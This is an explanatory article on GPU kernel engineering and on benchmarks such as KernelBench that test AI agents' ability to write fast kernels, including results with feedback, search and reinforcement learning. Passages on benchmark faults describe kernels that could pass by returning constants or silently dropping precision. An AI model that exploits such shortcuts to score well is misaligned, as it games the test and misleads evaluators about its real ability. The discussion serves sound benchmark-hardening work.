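# GPU kernel benchmarks as evidence of AI agents' skill at training systems engineering

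## What is a GPU kernel, and why test AI agents on writing one?

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and carries out one or more operations of an AI model, such as a matrix multiplication. Training a large language model means running kernels over and over on thousands of GPUs, so a faster kernel that produces the same result saves money and electricity. Writing fast kernels takes time and specialised skill, and researchers have begun to test AI agents on it. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run code, look at the result and try again. In the usual test, the agent receives working code for part of a model, written with the software library PyTorch, and has to produce a faster version that gives the same output.

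Researchers have tested agents on kernels more than on any other part of performance engineering. Some readers take the scores as evidence about whether AI systems could do the engineering behind large training runs, and so speed up AI development. How well the scores support that conclusion depends partly on what a kernel is and what makes one fast.

### How a GPU runs a kernel

A program that uses a GPU starts on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, which copies data to the GPU and launches kernels there. Each launch starts many threads, often millions, that run the same code in parallel. Each thread uses its index number to work out which piece of the data to handle. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains that threads are grouped into thread blocks, and that all the threads in a block run on the same streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of the GPU's many compute units. The H100, an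 NVIDIA data-centre GPU that several kernel benchmarks use, has 132 SMs in its most common server version. Blocks may run in any order, so with few exceptions one block cannot wait for another's result, and the programmer has to divide the work into independent pieces.

A kernel's speed depends as much on where its data sits as on the arithmetic. Each SM has a small amount of its own very fast memory, and all the SMs share a large, slower main memory, which NVIDIA calls global memory. The sizes below come from NVIDIA (2022), which introduced the H100, and NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide*.

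| Memory | Who can use it | Size on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | one thread | 256 KB per SM, split among its threads |
| Shared memory | the threads of one block | up to 228 KB per SM |
| L2 cache | all SMs | 50 MB |
| Main (global) memory | all SMs | 80 GB |

Shared memory is a scratchpad that the programmer's code fills explicitly. The whole chip has about 30 MB of it, too little to hold one 4096 by 4096 matrix in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, which takes 33.5 MB. How threads access main memory also matters. The GPU fetches data in pieces of 32 bytes, and according to NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, threads that read neighbouring 4-byte numbers use everything the GPU fetches, while threads that read numbers 32 bytes or more apart use only an eighth of it.

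The arithmetic units also differ in speed. Each SM of an H100 has four tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying small matrices and adding up the results. All the chip's tensor cores together can perform about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second (990 TFLOP/s), against 67 TFLOP/s for its general-purpose units working on 32-bit numbers. A matrix multiplication that doesn't use the tensor cores therefore leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16, twice the rate for ordinary matrices, because that figure applies to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros that the hardware can skip.

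Launching a kernel also takes time, on the scale of microseconds. Usually the CPU queues launches ahead of time, while earlier kernels are still running, so they add no delay. When the kernels are very short, though, the GPU runs out of work and sits idle until the next launch. Dozens of tasks in KernelBench, the best-known kernel benchmark, finished within microseconds on an H100, so launch overhead could hide the difference between a good kernel and a naive one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the inputs to address this. The running time of one task, which applies ReLU (an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero), rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

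Programmers write most kernels in CUDA or Triton. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and in its traditional style the programmer writes what each thread does. Triton is OpenAI's language and compiler. The programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data in Python-like code, and the compiler manages threads and shared memory.

### The shortest possible running time

A kernel's running time means little unless it is compared with the fastest time the hardware allows. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) introduced the model that most performance engineers use to estimate that limit. The only hardware facts it needs are the peak arithmetic rate and the memory bandwidth.

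Suppose a kernel has to perform F operations on a chip whose peak rate is P operations per second. The arithmetic then takes at least F/P seconds. If the kernel has to move B bytes to and from main memory, and the memory delivers W bytes per second, the transfers take at least B/W. A good kernel does both at once, loading the next piece of data while it computes on the present one. Even with perfect overlap, it cannot finish before the slower of the two:

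shortest time = the larger of F/P and B/W

This is the roofline bound, also called the speed-of-light bound. A kernel with no overlap would need the sum of the two times, and JAX's *All About Rooflines* points out that this sum is at most twice the larger one. So the simple formula is a decent estimate for any kernel that keeps its arithmetic units or its memory link busy.

Arithmetic limits a kernel's speed when F/P exceeds B/W, or equivalently when F/B exceeds P/W. The ratio F/B, the number of operations per byte moved, is the kernel's arithmetic intensity. On an H100, P/W is 990 trillion divided by 3.35 trillion, or about 295 operations per byte. Engineers call a kernel compute-bound if its intensity is above that value and memory-bound if it is below.

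The Stanford lab works through the multiplication of two 4096 by 4096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. Each of the 4096² output numbers needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so F is 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At 990 TFLOP/s, these take at least 0.138 ms. The kernel also has to read two matrices and write one, about 100 MB, which takes about 0.03 ms at 3.35 TB/s. Arithmetic is the limit here because it takes more than four times as long as moving the data. For ReLU on a matrix of the same size, memory bandwidth is the limit. ReLU needs one comparison for every four bytes moved, and moving the data takes 0.02 ms, about eighty times as long as the arithmetic.

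No real kernel reaches 0.138 ms. According to JAX's figures, GPUs of this kind usually reach 80 to 85% of their advertised peak, which would put an excellent kernel at 0.16 or 0.17 ms. The bound is still useful because a reported time below it means that the kernel or the timing is wrong. It holds only for a given number format and method of calculation. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as BF16 arithmetic, so a kernel that silently switched to 8 bits could beat the BF16 bound, even with accurate timing, without having done the task.

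### Tiling and fusion

The 0.03 ms for memory traffic assumes, generously, that the kernel reads each input matrix from main memory exactly once. In a naive kernel, each thread computes one output number by fetching a full row of the first matrix and a full column of the second. Together, the threads request about 275 GB, which main memory would need 82 ms to deliver. Caches would supply a good part of this data, but 82 ms is almost 600 times as long as 0.138 ms.

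Tiling closes most of this gap. The kernel divides the output matrix into square tiles and gives each tile to one thread block. The block loads a small piece of each input into shared memory, and its threads use every number in those pieces many times before loading the next pair. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* calculates that, with 16-bit numbers, a block performs 8 operations for each byte of input it loads when tiles are 16 by 16, and 32 when they are 64 by 64. For the matrices above, that means about 5 ms of memory traffic with the smaller tiles and 1.3 ms with the larger ones.

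Larger tiles would do better still, but they have to fit in the registers and shared memory of one SM. Since 32 operations per byte is still far from 295, the remaining improvement has to come from elsewhere, partly from the L2 cache. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* describes how to order the thread blocks so that those running at about the same time need the same tiles, and one read from main memory can serve several blocks. Kernel writing is hard in large part because choices like these interact, and the best combination changes with the matrix sizes and the GPU.

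Fusing operations into one kernel reduces transfers to and from main memory. A common step in a neural network multiplies two matrices, adds a bias (one learned number per column), then applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With three separate kernels, the first reads two matrices and writes their product. The second reads the product, adds the bias and writes the result. The third reads that result and writes the final output. Ignoring the small bias, that makes seven transfers of a full matrix between main memory and the chip. A fused kernel needs only three because the values are still in registers when a thread block finishes its tile, so each thread can add the bias and apply ReLU before writing the output.

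For the 4096 by 4096 case, the four memory trips saved would have moved 134 MB, which takes 0.04 ms. The three kernels together need at least 0.178 ms and the fused kernel at least 0.138 ms, so fusion alone could give a speedup of about 1.3. The L2 cache may absorb some of the extra traffic, which would shrink the gain, while saving two launches would add a little. Fusion helps more when arithmetic takes up less of the running time. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (Horace He, 2022) gives the example of taking the cosine of every number in an array twice in a row, where fusion cuts the memory trips from four to two and doubles the speed.

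Language models can find such fusions. In one KernelBench task, the reference code multiplies two matrices, halves the result, sums each row and scales the sums. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, combined all four steps into one kernel that ran about three times as fast as PyTorch. The fused kernel needs to store only one number per row instead of the full product.

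The significance of such a speedup depends on the baseline, the existing implementation that the new kernel has to beat. PyTorch's default "eager" mode runs operations one by one, so it cannot fuse them. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, performs many of the simpler fusions automatically. An agent that beats eager mode by fusing a bias and a ReLU may have done only what torch.compile would do if a user added one line of code.

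### Why evaluators chose kernels

Kernel writing is one part of training systems engineering, the work of making a large training run fast, correct and stable across many GPUs. Engineers in this field also decide how to split the model and data across machines and how GPUs exchange data, and they try to run that exchange at the same time as computation. They have to fit everything into memory and keep the run going when hardware fails. *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, is largely about how chips communicate and how to divide training among them.

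Measuring that whole job would be expensive, because a change to a large run may need hundreds of GPUs to test, and its harm may show only after days. Kernels are far easier to evaluate. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed their tasks so that a program could do all the grading. It runs the original code and the new kernel on five random inputs, compares the outputs and times both. Nobody has to write a sample solution, and the same task can be reused on a new GPU. Speed is also a finer measure than the pass or fail of most coding tests. The KernelBench score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a kernel is correct and beats the baseline by more than a chosen factor p, and evaluators can raise p as models improve.

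The tasks run in milliseconds, so an agent can learn within seconds whether an attempt compiled, whether it was correct and how long it took. Profiling tools can also show which part of the hardware limited its speed. This fast feedback suits agents, which can make many quick attempts and build on the best. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave most of the models it tested 300 attempts at each problem and ran every task on a single H100.

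METR chose kernels because they are a concrete bottleneck in AI development. Automating kernel writing could let developers train larger models on the hardware they already have, and could contribute to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR roughly estimates that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Good kernels can take years to arrive. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention, the central operation of the Transformer models behind today's chatbots, without sending a large intermediate matrix to main memory. It appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and Ouyang and colleagues note that adapting it to the H100's generation of GPUs took two years from their release. Such delays can also distort research, since a promising new model design may look slow only because nobody has yet written good kernels for it.

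Choosing a task that is so easy to grade has drawbacks, and METR itself lists what its version of KernelBench leaves out. The tasks use one GPU, so they don't test communication between GPUs. They cover only a model's forward calculation, as when it answers a query, and omit the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model during training. Checking that outputs match to within 0.01 also cannot show whether a kernel's small numerical errors would destabilise a training run.

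## What does KernelBench measure, and what did it first find?

KernelBench has 250 scored tasks, each a short Python file. The file defines a class, Model, whose forward function contains the PyTorch operations to speed up. Separate functions generate random inputs of a fixed size. The language model has to return a new class, ModelNew, which accepts the same inputs and produces the same outputs but runs custom code. In an example from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, Model adds two lists of 128 numbers, and ModelNew replaces PyTorch's addition with a CUDA kernel in which each thread adds one pair. The rest of the file compiles and launches the kernel.

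The language model decides which operations to replace and how. It can fuse several into one kernel, change the algorithm, or leave parts of the calculation to PyTorch. It can also tailor the kernel to the exact input size, since the grader tests only that size. The lab allowed this because it wanted to produce specialised kernels with little effort, not kernels that work for every size.

The tasks use 32-bit numbers, but the grader's tolerance of 0.01 is loose enough that a kernel can calculate in 16 bits and still pass. The grader uses five random inputs. To check whether five were enough, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab tested 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 crashed, failed to compile or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others,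 so more inputs of the same kind would not have changed any result. They also would not have caught errors that appear only on unusual data.

### The four levels

The levels differ in how many PyTorch operations a task contains. Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation each. Eighteen multiply a matrix by something, including one that multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. Another 34 are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image or signal. Most of Level 1 is hard to speed up because PyTorch passes these operations to libraries that experts have tuned for years.

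The 100 tasks of Level 2 are sequences of three to six operations. A script randomly picked a matrix multiplication or convolution and the operations to follow it, and a language model turned the list into PyTorch code. One task multiplies two matrices, applies Swish (a smooth function similar to ReLU) and scales the result. Random selection produced some sequences that would be odd in a real model, such as a convolution followed by the same activation function twice. Level 2 mostly tests fusion, since every task has operations that can be fused.

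Level 3 has 50 whole architectures, including AlexNet (an image classifier from 2012) and MiniGPT (a small language model). METR describes most of them as "classic" designs from the mid-2010s. A correct solution may contain very little custom code. For LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, one language model wrote a kernel only for ReLU and left the convolutions and matrix multiplications to PyTorch. A high share of correct answers on Level 3 therefore doesn't mean a model can write the kernels for a whole network.

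A fourth level contains 20 models from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them. Each PyTorch file only loads a model by name, so the solver has to find and change the relevant code in Hugging Face's library. The Stanford lab called these tasks "aspirational" and published no scores for them. METR also left them out, because a fair test would have required a scaffold (the software around the model being tested) that could search that library.

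### How fast_p works

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab needed one number that covers both correctness and speed. If it had averaged the speedups of correct kernels, a model that solves very few tasks could have scored about as well as one that solves many. On Level 2, for example, the lab reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote correct kernels for 10% of tasks and DeepSeek R1 for 62%, but the average speedups of those kernels were almost the same, 1.03 and 1.04.

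The lab's score, fast_p, counts tasks instead. For N tasks, it is

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1(kernel i is correct and speedup i > p)

where the sum runs over all tasks, and 1(...) equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if it doesn't. The speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's, each averaged over 100 runs.

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks. A model gets one wrong and solves the others with speedups over PyTorch of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5. Three of the four kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 75%. Two are faster than PyTorch, so fast_1 is 50%. One is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 25%.

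If the best kernel in this example ran 25 times as fast as PyTorch instead of 2.5 times, all three scores would stay the same. They also don't depend on how slow the slow kernels are. In the lab's own results, the best speedup was 1.002 on one convolution task and 13.2 on the diagonal-matrix task, and each counts as one success in fast_1. The smaller gain may not be real, because individual timings varied by up to 3%, so the average of 100 runs could easily be off by 0.2%. METR counted a task as sped up only if the gain exceeded 2%.

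Reporting fast_p at several thresholds recovers some of this information, but most comparisons quote only fast_1. METR instead used the geometric mean of the speedups, counting every failed or slower kernel as 1 because a user could keep the original code. In the four-task example this gives 1.34, and it would rise to 2.39 if the best speedup were 25. METR's figure reflects the size of the gains, but a few very large speedups can raise it a lot, and it doesn't show how often the model failed.

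### The one-shot results of February 2025

For its first full set of results, the Stanford lab gave seven models one attempt at each task. The prompt contained the addition example and the new task, but no error messages or timings. The lab ran the kernels on an L40S, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU with about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth. The table gives fast_1 for Levels 1, 2 and 3, first against PyTorch's eager mode and then against torch.compile.

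| Model | Eager: L1 | L2 | L3 | torch.compile: L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

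R1 and o1, both reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer, did best overall. R1 wrote a kernel that ran faster than eager mode on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3, and o1 did so on 10%, 24% and 12%. These results are now dated, because the models are from 2024 and January 2025 and had no chance to test their code. In the same paper, ten rounds of feedback doubled R1's Level 2 score.

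Many of the kernels were correct but slow. R1 wrote correct kernels for 67% of Level 1 tasks, but on average they took about twice as long as PyTorch. For multiplying two square matrices, the best kernel from any of the seven models took more than six times as long as PyTorch. Most of the kernels didn't use techniques such as tiling, and the lab found none that used the tensor cores successfully.

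Fusion did not make up for this. R1 correctly combined all three steps of the Swish task into one kernel, which saved several trips to main memory. But each thread computed one output number without tiling, and the kernel took five times as long as PyTorch's separate ones. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that in *KernelBenchX*, a later benchmark with 176 tasks, 46.6% of correct kernels were still slower than eager mode.

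The largest gain came from the diagonal-matrix task. The PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and then does an ordinary matrix multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel gets the same result by multiplying each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, and it ran 13 times as fast. The improvement is real, but its size mostly reflects how wasteful the original code was. Gains on other single operations were much smaller. At least one model beat eager mode on 22 of the 100 Level 1 tasks, and on eight of those the best speedup was below 1.1.

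### Why torch.compile was easier to beat on Level 1

On Level 1, every model scored higher against torch.compile than against PyTorch's eager mode, even though one would expect the compiler to be harder to beat. R1's score rose from 12% against eager mode to 38% against torch.compile. A single operation usually leaves the compiler little to fuse, and compiled code has some extra overhead each time it runs, which matters most when the operation is short. This overhead is separate from compilation time, which the lab did not count.

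One convolution took 0.47 ms in eager mode and 1.34 ms with torch.compile. In a separate experiment with feedback, R1 got its own kernel for this task down to 1.13 ms. That kernel would count as a success against torch.compile, although eager mode is more than twice as fast.

On Levels 2 and 3, where there are operations to fuse, torch.compile was generally faster than eager mode. o1's Level 2 score fell from 24% against eager mode to 19% against the compiler's default setting, and to 8% against a setting that searches longer for fast code. R1 did better, scoring 37% and 29% against the same two settings. To interpret a claim that a kernel beats torch.compile, readers therefore need to know which setting the evaluators used and whether eager mode was faster still. The safest baseline for each task is the fastest of PyTorch's own options.

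### Crashes, wrong outputs and different GPUs

The lab sorted failed kernels into those that did not run and those that ran but gave a wrong output. Kernels in the first group may fail to compile, access memory they shouldn't, or crash in some other way. In the sample of 100 kernels described above, 27 did not run and 23 ran but returned wrong values or an output of the wrong shape.

Reasoning models failed on fewer than 55% of tasks and the other models on more than 70%. Nearly all of that difference came from crashes. Among kernels that ran, wrong outputs were similarly common for every model. Crashes are easier to fix, because a compiler error points to a line of code, while a wrong output doesn't show where the mistake is. When the lab let R1 see its errors and revise its kernels, almost all the remaining failures were wrong outputs. The lab suspects that scarce training data partly explains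 the errors, since CUDA makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of code.

More ambitious kernels failed more often, so a model could score lower while attempting better engineering. When the prompt included three examples of optimised kernels, one of them a tiled matrix multiplication, o1 used tiling, and 77% of its matrix multiplications on Level 1 ran faster than without the examples. Its time for one standard multiplication fell from 3.39 to 2.46 ms, still far from PyTorch's 0.40 ms. But o1 also made more mistakes. On Level 2, its share of correct kernels fell from 56% to 39%, and its fast_1 score fell from 24% to 16%.

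The programming language also mattered. When the lab asked for Triton instead of CUDA, R1's Level 2 score dropped from 36% to 13%, and many of the errors involved Triton itself. The lab again attributes this to models having less Triton in their training data.

Scores also changed with the GPU. The lab timed the kernels that the models had written for the first test on five other NVIDIA GPUs, comparing them with PyTorch on the same chip. R1's Level 2 score was 36% on the L40S, 42% on the H100 and 47% on the A10G. Its Level 1 score ranged from 12% on the L40S to 22% on the T4, an older and much slower chip. R1's code was the same on every GPU, so a difference of ten percentage points between two published scores may come from the hardware alone.

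Telling the models which GPU they were writing for did not help much. With the H100's specifications in the prompt, R1's Level 2 score on that chip was 35%, compared with 42% without them. The specifications did lead R1 to try tensor-core instructions in about half of the Level 1 matrix multiplications, but most of those kernels failed to compile.

### What version 0.1 repaired

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab updated KernelBench to version 0.1 in July 2025, after users had found faults in the tasks. One fault was that some tasks were so short that the overhead of launching a kernel distorted the measured speedup. If a launch takes 5 microseconds, a kernel that cuts computing time from 8 to 4 microseconds cuts the total from 13 to 9, so the measured speedup is 1.4 instead of 2. Launch overhead can also make a kernel look better than it is. Three operations of 2 microseconds each take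 21 microseconds with three launches but 11 with one, so merging them nearly doubles the speed even if the computing is no faster. On inputs of realistic size, that gain would almost disappear.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the tasks on Levels 1 and 2, aiming for a running time between 1 and 15 ms on an H100. It reports that a sum along one dimension of an array went from 0.015 to 5.41 ms, and a batch of matrix multiplications from 0.104 to 8.47 ms. At 5 ms, a 5-microsecond kernel launch takes only a thousandth of the total time. The lab shrank tasks that had taken longer than 15 ms to keep the whole benchmark quick to run.

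Other tasks had outputs that barely depended on the input. One example is mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive shares that add up to one, so their average is always 1/n. A kernel can write that constant without reading the input and pass every test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives another example, relu(x − 2), which is always zero if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. A model that spots such a shortcut may be doing correct algebra, but the large speedup it gets is not evidence of skill at writing kernels.

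METR had already searched for such tasks in its own evaluation. It removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because a kernel that returns only zeros would be within the tolerance. It also removed those whose outputs hardly changed between random inputs or hardly varied along one dimension. METR dropped 45 of the 250 tasks, though the Stanford lab puts the number at 43.

The number of faulty tasks depends on the criteria. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) used similar filters and also had a language model look for tasks whose original code does needless work. *KernelFoundry* (2026) argues that two of these criteria are too strict, because an output with only two values along one dimension may naturally vary little, and every model is compared against the same baseline even if that baseline is wasteful. Without those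 two criteria, 223 tasks remain.

The Stanford lab preferred repairing tasks to deleting them. It kept some that METR had flagged, because real models contain the same operations. On Level 1 it replaced two tasks and corrected others whose outputs had collapsed to nearly zero. On Level 2 it rearranged sequences of operations that cancelled out. In one, softmax was applied to an average that was a single number, so the result was always 1. On Level 3 it changed the recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. The old versions kept that memory between calls, so the output could depend on what the grader had run before. The new versions take the memory as an input and return it.

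Version 0.1 can also generate more varied test data, such as strictly positive numbers or numbers with occasional extreme values, but evaluators have to turn this option on. The default is still a normal distribution. The update also left some loopholes in the grader.

Because so many tasks changed, scores on version 0.1 can't be compared with scores from February 2025, even for the same model and GPU. Many papers still report results under the original protocol, and *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) predicts that retesting those results with stricter checks would lead to substantially different conclusions.

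## How much do feedback, search and training improve the kernels?

The first KernelBench results came from models that had one attempt and could not run their code. Engineers don't write kernels that way, and researchers soon gave the models more chances. The method that uses the least compute is to ask for many kernels and keep the best. Feedback adds a little compute to each attempt, a search may run hundreds of attempts per task, and reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

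### Many attempts at the same task

In repeated sampling, the evaluator sends the same prompt many times, with the model's randomness turned up so that the answers differ. A task counts as solved if at least one of the resulting kernels is correct and faster than PyTorch. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab tried this with DeepSeek V3, the model's Level 2 score rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with 100.

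That is a large gain, but V3's chance of success varied widely between tasks. If it had a 4% chance on every task, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.96^100, or 98%. The actual score was 37%, so its chance on many tasks must have been far below 4%. Repeated sampling does little on tasks a model almost never gets right, such as the 34 convolution tasks in Level 1 for which V3 didn't write a single correct kernel in 100 attempts.

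The first few extra samples can bring most of the benefit. In *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), an agent built on a small model with 7 billion parameters solved 24 percentage points more tasks with two samples per round than with one. Going from four samples to eight added only 3 points and doubled the amount of testing.

### Showing the model its errors and timings

The revision tests use the same grader but return its results to the model. The Stanford lab gave each model ten turns per task and varied the information the model saw before each new attempt. The table shows DeepSeek R1's fast_1 scores, with eager mode as the baseline.

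| What R1 saw | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task (one attempt) | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Its previous kernel | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| Also errors, test results and running time | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| Also a profiler's breakdown of the time | 43% | 72% | 18% |

The lab summarises the improvement as a rise from 12%, 36% and 12% on Levels 1, 2 and 3 to 43%, 72% and 18%. The 12% starting point for Level 3 matches o1's one-shot score. R1 started from 2% on that level, so its gain was larger than in the lab's summary.

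On Level 1, most of R1's improvement came from seeing errors and test results. Weaker models made less use of them. On Level 2, V3 reached 14% with ten independent samples but no more than 7% with ten turns of revision, whatever feedback it got.

The profiler in this experiment reported only how long each operation took. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute also measures what the hardware is doing while a kernel runs. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) builds an agent around it, with one model as the "Coder" and another as the "Judge". The Coder writes a kernel, and the system compiles and tests it. If the kernel fails, the Judge suggests a correction based on the error. If it passes, the Judge uses the profiler's measurements and the GPU's specifications to diagnose what is limiting the speed and suggest one change. The Coder then revises the kernel, and after ten rounds the system keeps the fastest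 correct version.

One example is a kernel for cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error used in training. The profiler showed that 23.7% of the active groups of threads were waiting for other threads in their block to catch up. The Judge suggested letting threads pass values directly between registers, which would cut the number of waiting points per block from 16 to 2. The speedup over PyTorch rose from 1.66x to 2.42x. In a later round the kernel gave wrong results, and the Judge traced the error to a variable that one thread had never set.

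Zhang and colleagues also tested corrections and optimisation advice separately on all 250 tasks, using OpenAI's o3 both to write the kernels and to give the advice. One attempt without feedback gave correct kernels for 57.6% of tasks and a mean speedup of 0.68. Corrections alone raised these figures to 97.6% and 1.22. With optimisation advice alone, the agent solved fewer tasks (88.4%), but the mean speedup was higher, at 1.51. With both, it solved 97.6% of tasks with a mean speedup of 1.68.

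The full agent's median speedup was a modest 1.11, but each kernel cost only about $0.30 in model fees and took 26.5 minutes on one GPU. On a sample of 25 tasks, increasing the number of rounds from ten to thirty raised the mean speedup from 1.77 to 2.27.

Zhang and colleagues chose 24 profiler measurements that correlated with running time for the Judge to use. When they gave it everything the profiler recorded instead, the mean speedup on the 25 tasks fell from 1.77 to 1.41 and the cost per kernel rose to about $1. *Less is more* (2026) trained a system to choose the measurements for each kind of kernel. It reached a speedup of 2.11 after seven rounds, while CudaForge reached 1.85 after four rounds in about the same time.

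### METR's search over hundreds of attempts

METR combined many attempts with feedback in February 2025. It added 14 newer tasks, as "Level 5", to the 205 KernelBench tasks left after its filtering. The new tasks came from models such as DeepSeek-V3, Llama and the video generator Hunyuan Video, and from state space models, an alternative to the Transformer. METR scaled them down to fit on one H100.

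Its agent, KernelAgent, runs eight attempts in parallel. When one finishes, the agent picks either a finished kernel or the original code, based on how fast each is, and starts a new attempt from there. This tree search lets the agent try several changes to the same kernel and return to an earlier version when a series of changes doesn't help. The limit was 300 attempts per task, or 40 for o1, which cost eight times as much. The agent could use PyTorch, Triton or CUDA, and the prompts included documentation for Triton and CUDA.

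METR took the fastest kernel for each task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and found an average speedup of 1.81x. The kernels from the original KernelBench agents, which used the same three models, averaged 1.05x. o3-mini, which was new at the time, averaged 1.81x by itself, and the best kernels from all the models together averaged 2.01x. The best kernel was more than 5% faster than the original on 93% of tasks, and the largest speedup was 30x.

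METR attributes the difference between 1.05 and 1.81 mainly to the scaffold and its work on the prompts, not to better models. It spent about four engineer-weeks on the project and up to $35 per task, compared with less than $1 in the original test. The first KernelBench scores are a clear case of what evaluators call under-elicitation, when a test brings out less than the model can do. A KernelBench score depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model, so a low one is weak evidence that the model can't do the work.

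METR's figures were probably too low as well. Speedups were still rising at 200 to 300 attempts, roughly following a power law, so each further gain takes a multiple of the previous effort. METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels from Levels 1 to 3. This closed almost all of GPT-4o's gap to o3-mini on Level 5, although that level's 14 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

On average, optimising a task with o3-mini saved money overall if the user would otherwise run the original code for more than 27 hours on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, a 27-hour job takes about 15 hours, so the search cost about as much as 12 hours of H100 time. A human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one saves money only on a much larger job. METR therefore thought such agents could be useful for small projects that spend only hundreds of dollars on computing.

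METR did not conclude that the agents could replace kernel engineers. The agents started from plain PyTorch, which is much easier to beat than tuned CUDA. They failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints. METR also estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimising each model architecture for use, around 100,000 times the resources the agents had.

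Evolutionary search, which Sakana AI used for its CUDA Engineer, differs from METR's method mainly in the prompt. The model sees several earlier kernels with their speedups, so it can compare them and combine their ideas. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that showed up to four good kernels at a time. With R1, the number of tasks with a speedup above 1.01 rose from 18 to 162 out of 250, and the median speedup rose from 0.75 to 1.17.

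Large searches also take a lot of GPU time. The search in *KernelOPT* (2026) took about 1,100 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, for 270 tasks. The average was about four hours per task, but one Level 3 architecture took 66 hours.

### Training on kernel tasks

Sampling and search leave the model unchanged, so the next task takes as much compute as the last. Reinforcement learning is meant to make the model itself better at writing kernels. The model writes a group of kernels for a task, and the grader scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make kernels like the above-average ones more likely and kernels like the rest less likely.

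Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 180 tasks from Levels 1 and 2. An incorrect kernel scored zero. A correct one scored

0.3 + PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time

so a correct kernel at half PyTorch's speed got 0.8. When they trained the model on single attempts, progress stopped after about 50 steps. Many kernels were one small fix away from working but still scored zero, so the model had no reason to write more like them.

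They then let the model revise each kernel over four turns, and rewarded each turn for later scores as well as its own. A turn's reward was its own score, plus 0.4 times the next score, plus 0.4² times the one after that, and so on. Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct at half PyTorch's speed, and the third is correct and 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8, so the first turn's reward from these three kernels is 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4² × 1.8, or about 0.61.

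Baronio and colleagues tested the trained model, Kevin, on 100 tasks it had not seen in training, with 16 separate chains of eight turns per task. The share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the mean speedup of the best kernels from 0.53 to 1.10. Failed tasks count as 0 in this mean but would count as 1 in METR's, so the two can't be compared. Training on single attempts also led to correct kernels on 82% of tasks, but the mean speedup was only 0.85.

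The same experiment compared revision with sampling at an equal number of kernels. Kevin reached 1.10 with 16 chains of eight turns and 0.65 with 128 independent attempts. The untrained model also did better with revision, but the difference was smaller (0.53 against 0.42).

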